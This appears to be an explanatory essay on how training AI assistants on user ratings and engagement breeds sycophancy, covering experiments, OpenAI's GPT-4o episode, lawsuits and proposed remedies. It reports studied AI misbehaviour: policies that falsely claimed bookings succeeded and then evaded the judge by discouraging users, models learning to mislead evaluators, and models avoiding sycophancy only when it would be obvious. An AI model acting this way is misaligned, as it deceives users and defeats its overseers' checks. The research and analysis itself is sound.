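Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the damage, one of which was to mix in publicly available safety data. In therapy-style talk, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought it had worked.

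The other approach was to have an LLM judge discard conversations in which the assistant seemed harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, the judge caught false claims of success, so the policy stopped making them and steered users away from booking instead. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

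The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, which invites the objection that they built in the reward for harm. Their main answer is that only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones. They concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, but say that repeated tests on real people would be very expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead real human evaluators.

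That answer is persuasive about the incentive but doesn't show how quickly a real product would go wrong. Simulated users rate whatever the researchers ask them to, whereas users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of turns. At that rate, a million responses would yield 6,000 ratings, of which 120 would come from the vulnerable 2% of users. A small company might never collect enough ratings for a model to learn the pattern, but OpenAI could collect enough from ChatGPT quickly.

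### How real people rate sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a narrator's account of a quarrel and an AI response that either supported the narrator or didn't. Online commenters had judged the narrator to be wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One of the chatbots was sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

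| Effect of sycophancy | Reading about a quarrel | Discussing their own |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the narrator) were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* has three experiments and 2,405 participants. The experiments measured intentions, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's relationship suffered.

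Judging by the margin of error in the live experiment, a nine per cent difference means that if we picked one random user of each chatbot, the user of the sycophantic one would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning can turn even a 59–41 preference into something the policy does almost every time, as in the earlier example of short and long answers.

People also choose sycophantic AI when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice.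 Elsewhere in the paper, participants who had used a sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, possibly because talking over a conflict with it left them with a worse view of the other person.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two had mild or strong instructions to be sycophantic. They first ran benchmarks, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written.

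| Version | Correct after pressure | Sided with both parties to the same conflict | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Gain in writing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The people who discussed policy rated the objective version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. The differences in final writing quality were too small to distinguish from chance.

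However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Its results are still compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbot was about as agreeable as an ordinary commercial model. In both studies, people preferred the usual amount of sycophancy to less of it. A reward model trained on such ratings would push the policy to become as agreeable as current chatbots. It wouldn't penalise the policy for becoming more agreeable than that, though it might not reward it.

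Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so they couldn't have noticed that the strongly sycophantic version abandons correct answers. The study therefore doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

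### Engagement and wellbeing

Engagement is an even less direct measure of benefit than a rating. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes.

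A count of messages gives one person who sends 100 a day as much influence as 20 people who send five each. If the heaviest users are also the worst off, a policy trained to increase messages will learn mostly from people whose behaviour is a poor guide to what helps.

Serious harm is also too rare for an ordinary A/B test to detect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test would need about 2.4 million users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that share. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and some others argue that it is still uncertain how far AI causes such crises.

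Commercial pressure can discourage caution. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

This conflict has also led to legal action. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the suits cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and build dependency. No court has ruled on these allegations.

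### Remedies and the evidence for them

Later ratings can correct hasty judgements and expose hidden failures. For example, if an assistant asks about a booking after the travel date, the user can say whether the ticket existed. Chai's experiments offer some indirect support, since the label that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure it.

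Collecting feedback later does little to stop the reward from favouring agreement with the user, though. HH's users came back more often, so a reward based on return visits would also have favoured it. A user who was told that a quarrel was the other person's fault may be just as pleased with that advice a month later, and the feedback doesn't include the other person's view.

**Separate rewards for accuracy and safety.** OpenAI's account suggests that a separate reward can limit sycophancy as long as that reward has enough weight. In the invented example, the candid answer wins only if user feedback has less than a third of the weight. A minimum standard for accuracy, like the helpfulness condition suggested for hearts, would be more reliable than a weight.

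The standard has to cover the situations in which the wrong behaviour appears. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored between 53% and 54% on neutral knowledge questions, and the large differences appeared only when a user argued back. A developer who rewarded accuracy on neutral questions alone would have rated all four about the same. Personal advice often has no correct answer to check against. The simulated booking agent also showed that a policy can learn harmful behaviour that a judge overlooks.

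After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add pre-release tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A single test isn't enough, because a model that is more sycophantic in one way can be less sycophantic in another. For example, when users said that they liked a piece of work, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini became more positive about it in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version.

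Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of conversation used in training, since public benchmarks may never trigger behaviour aimed at a few users. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside evaluator can't easily inspect the responses. Training against the tests is also risky. Goldman (2025) quotes Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, warning that a model might learn only to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". The simulated booking agent did something similar when it switched from lying to gentle discouragement.

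**Experts can be given the power to block a launch.** OpenAI promised that problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, could now stop a release even when A/B tests look good. The evidence for this remedy is mostly the April update, when testers were right about a problem that the measurements missed. One success doesn't tell us how often experts would block a good update. A company could find out by recording the experts' verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

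When experts overrule users, the users are likely to complain. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and a review by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still used the model every day.

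### What raters and experts miss

User feedback also revealed the fault in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's offline tests had missed. Users identified it within two days of the release in public complaints, which contained far more information than a thumbs-down. A company that had stopped listening to users would have taken longer to notice the fault.

Guidelines for raters also go out of date. OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Raters who follow instructions written for coding and homework questions may not know what a good answer to a grieving person looks like. The people asking do know something about this, even if they sometimes reward the wrong answer.

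Internal tests can have the opposite fault and miss real improvements. According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user choices scored little better on science and reasoning, but did far better than expected with voters on LM Arena. Some of those votes may have rewarded flattery, but others may have rewarded clearer explanations or a friendlier tone, which a science test doesn't measure.

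Paid raters can also be manipulated, and Williams and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to raters too. But raters are harder to target than users, because the policy usually has no information about them and so can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. A user's own messages may reveal loneliness or a craving for approval.

The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective version may also be useful to a developer, since people may have objected to its manner rather than its candour. The developer could collect several responses that are equally accurate and equally ready to disagree with the user, and use people's preferences only to choose among them. The policy could then learn a kinder way to tell someone that a business plan won't work, without getting any reward for saying that it will.
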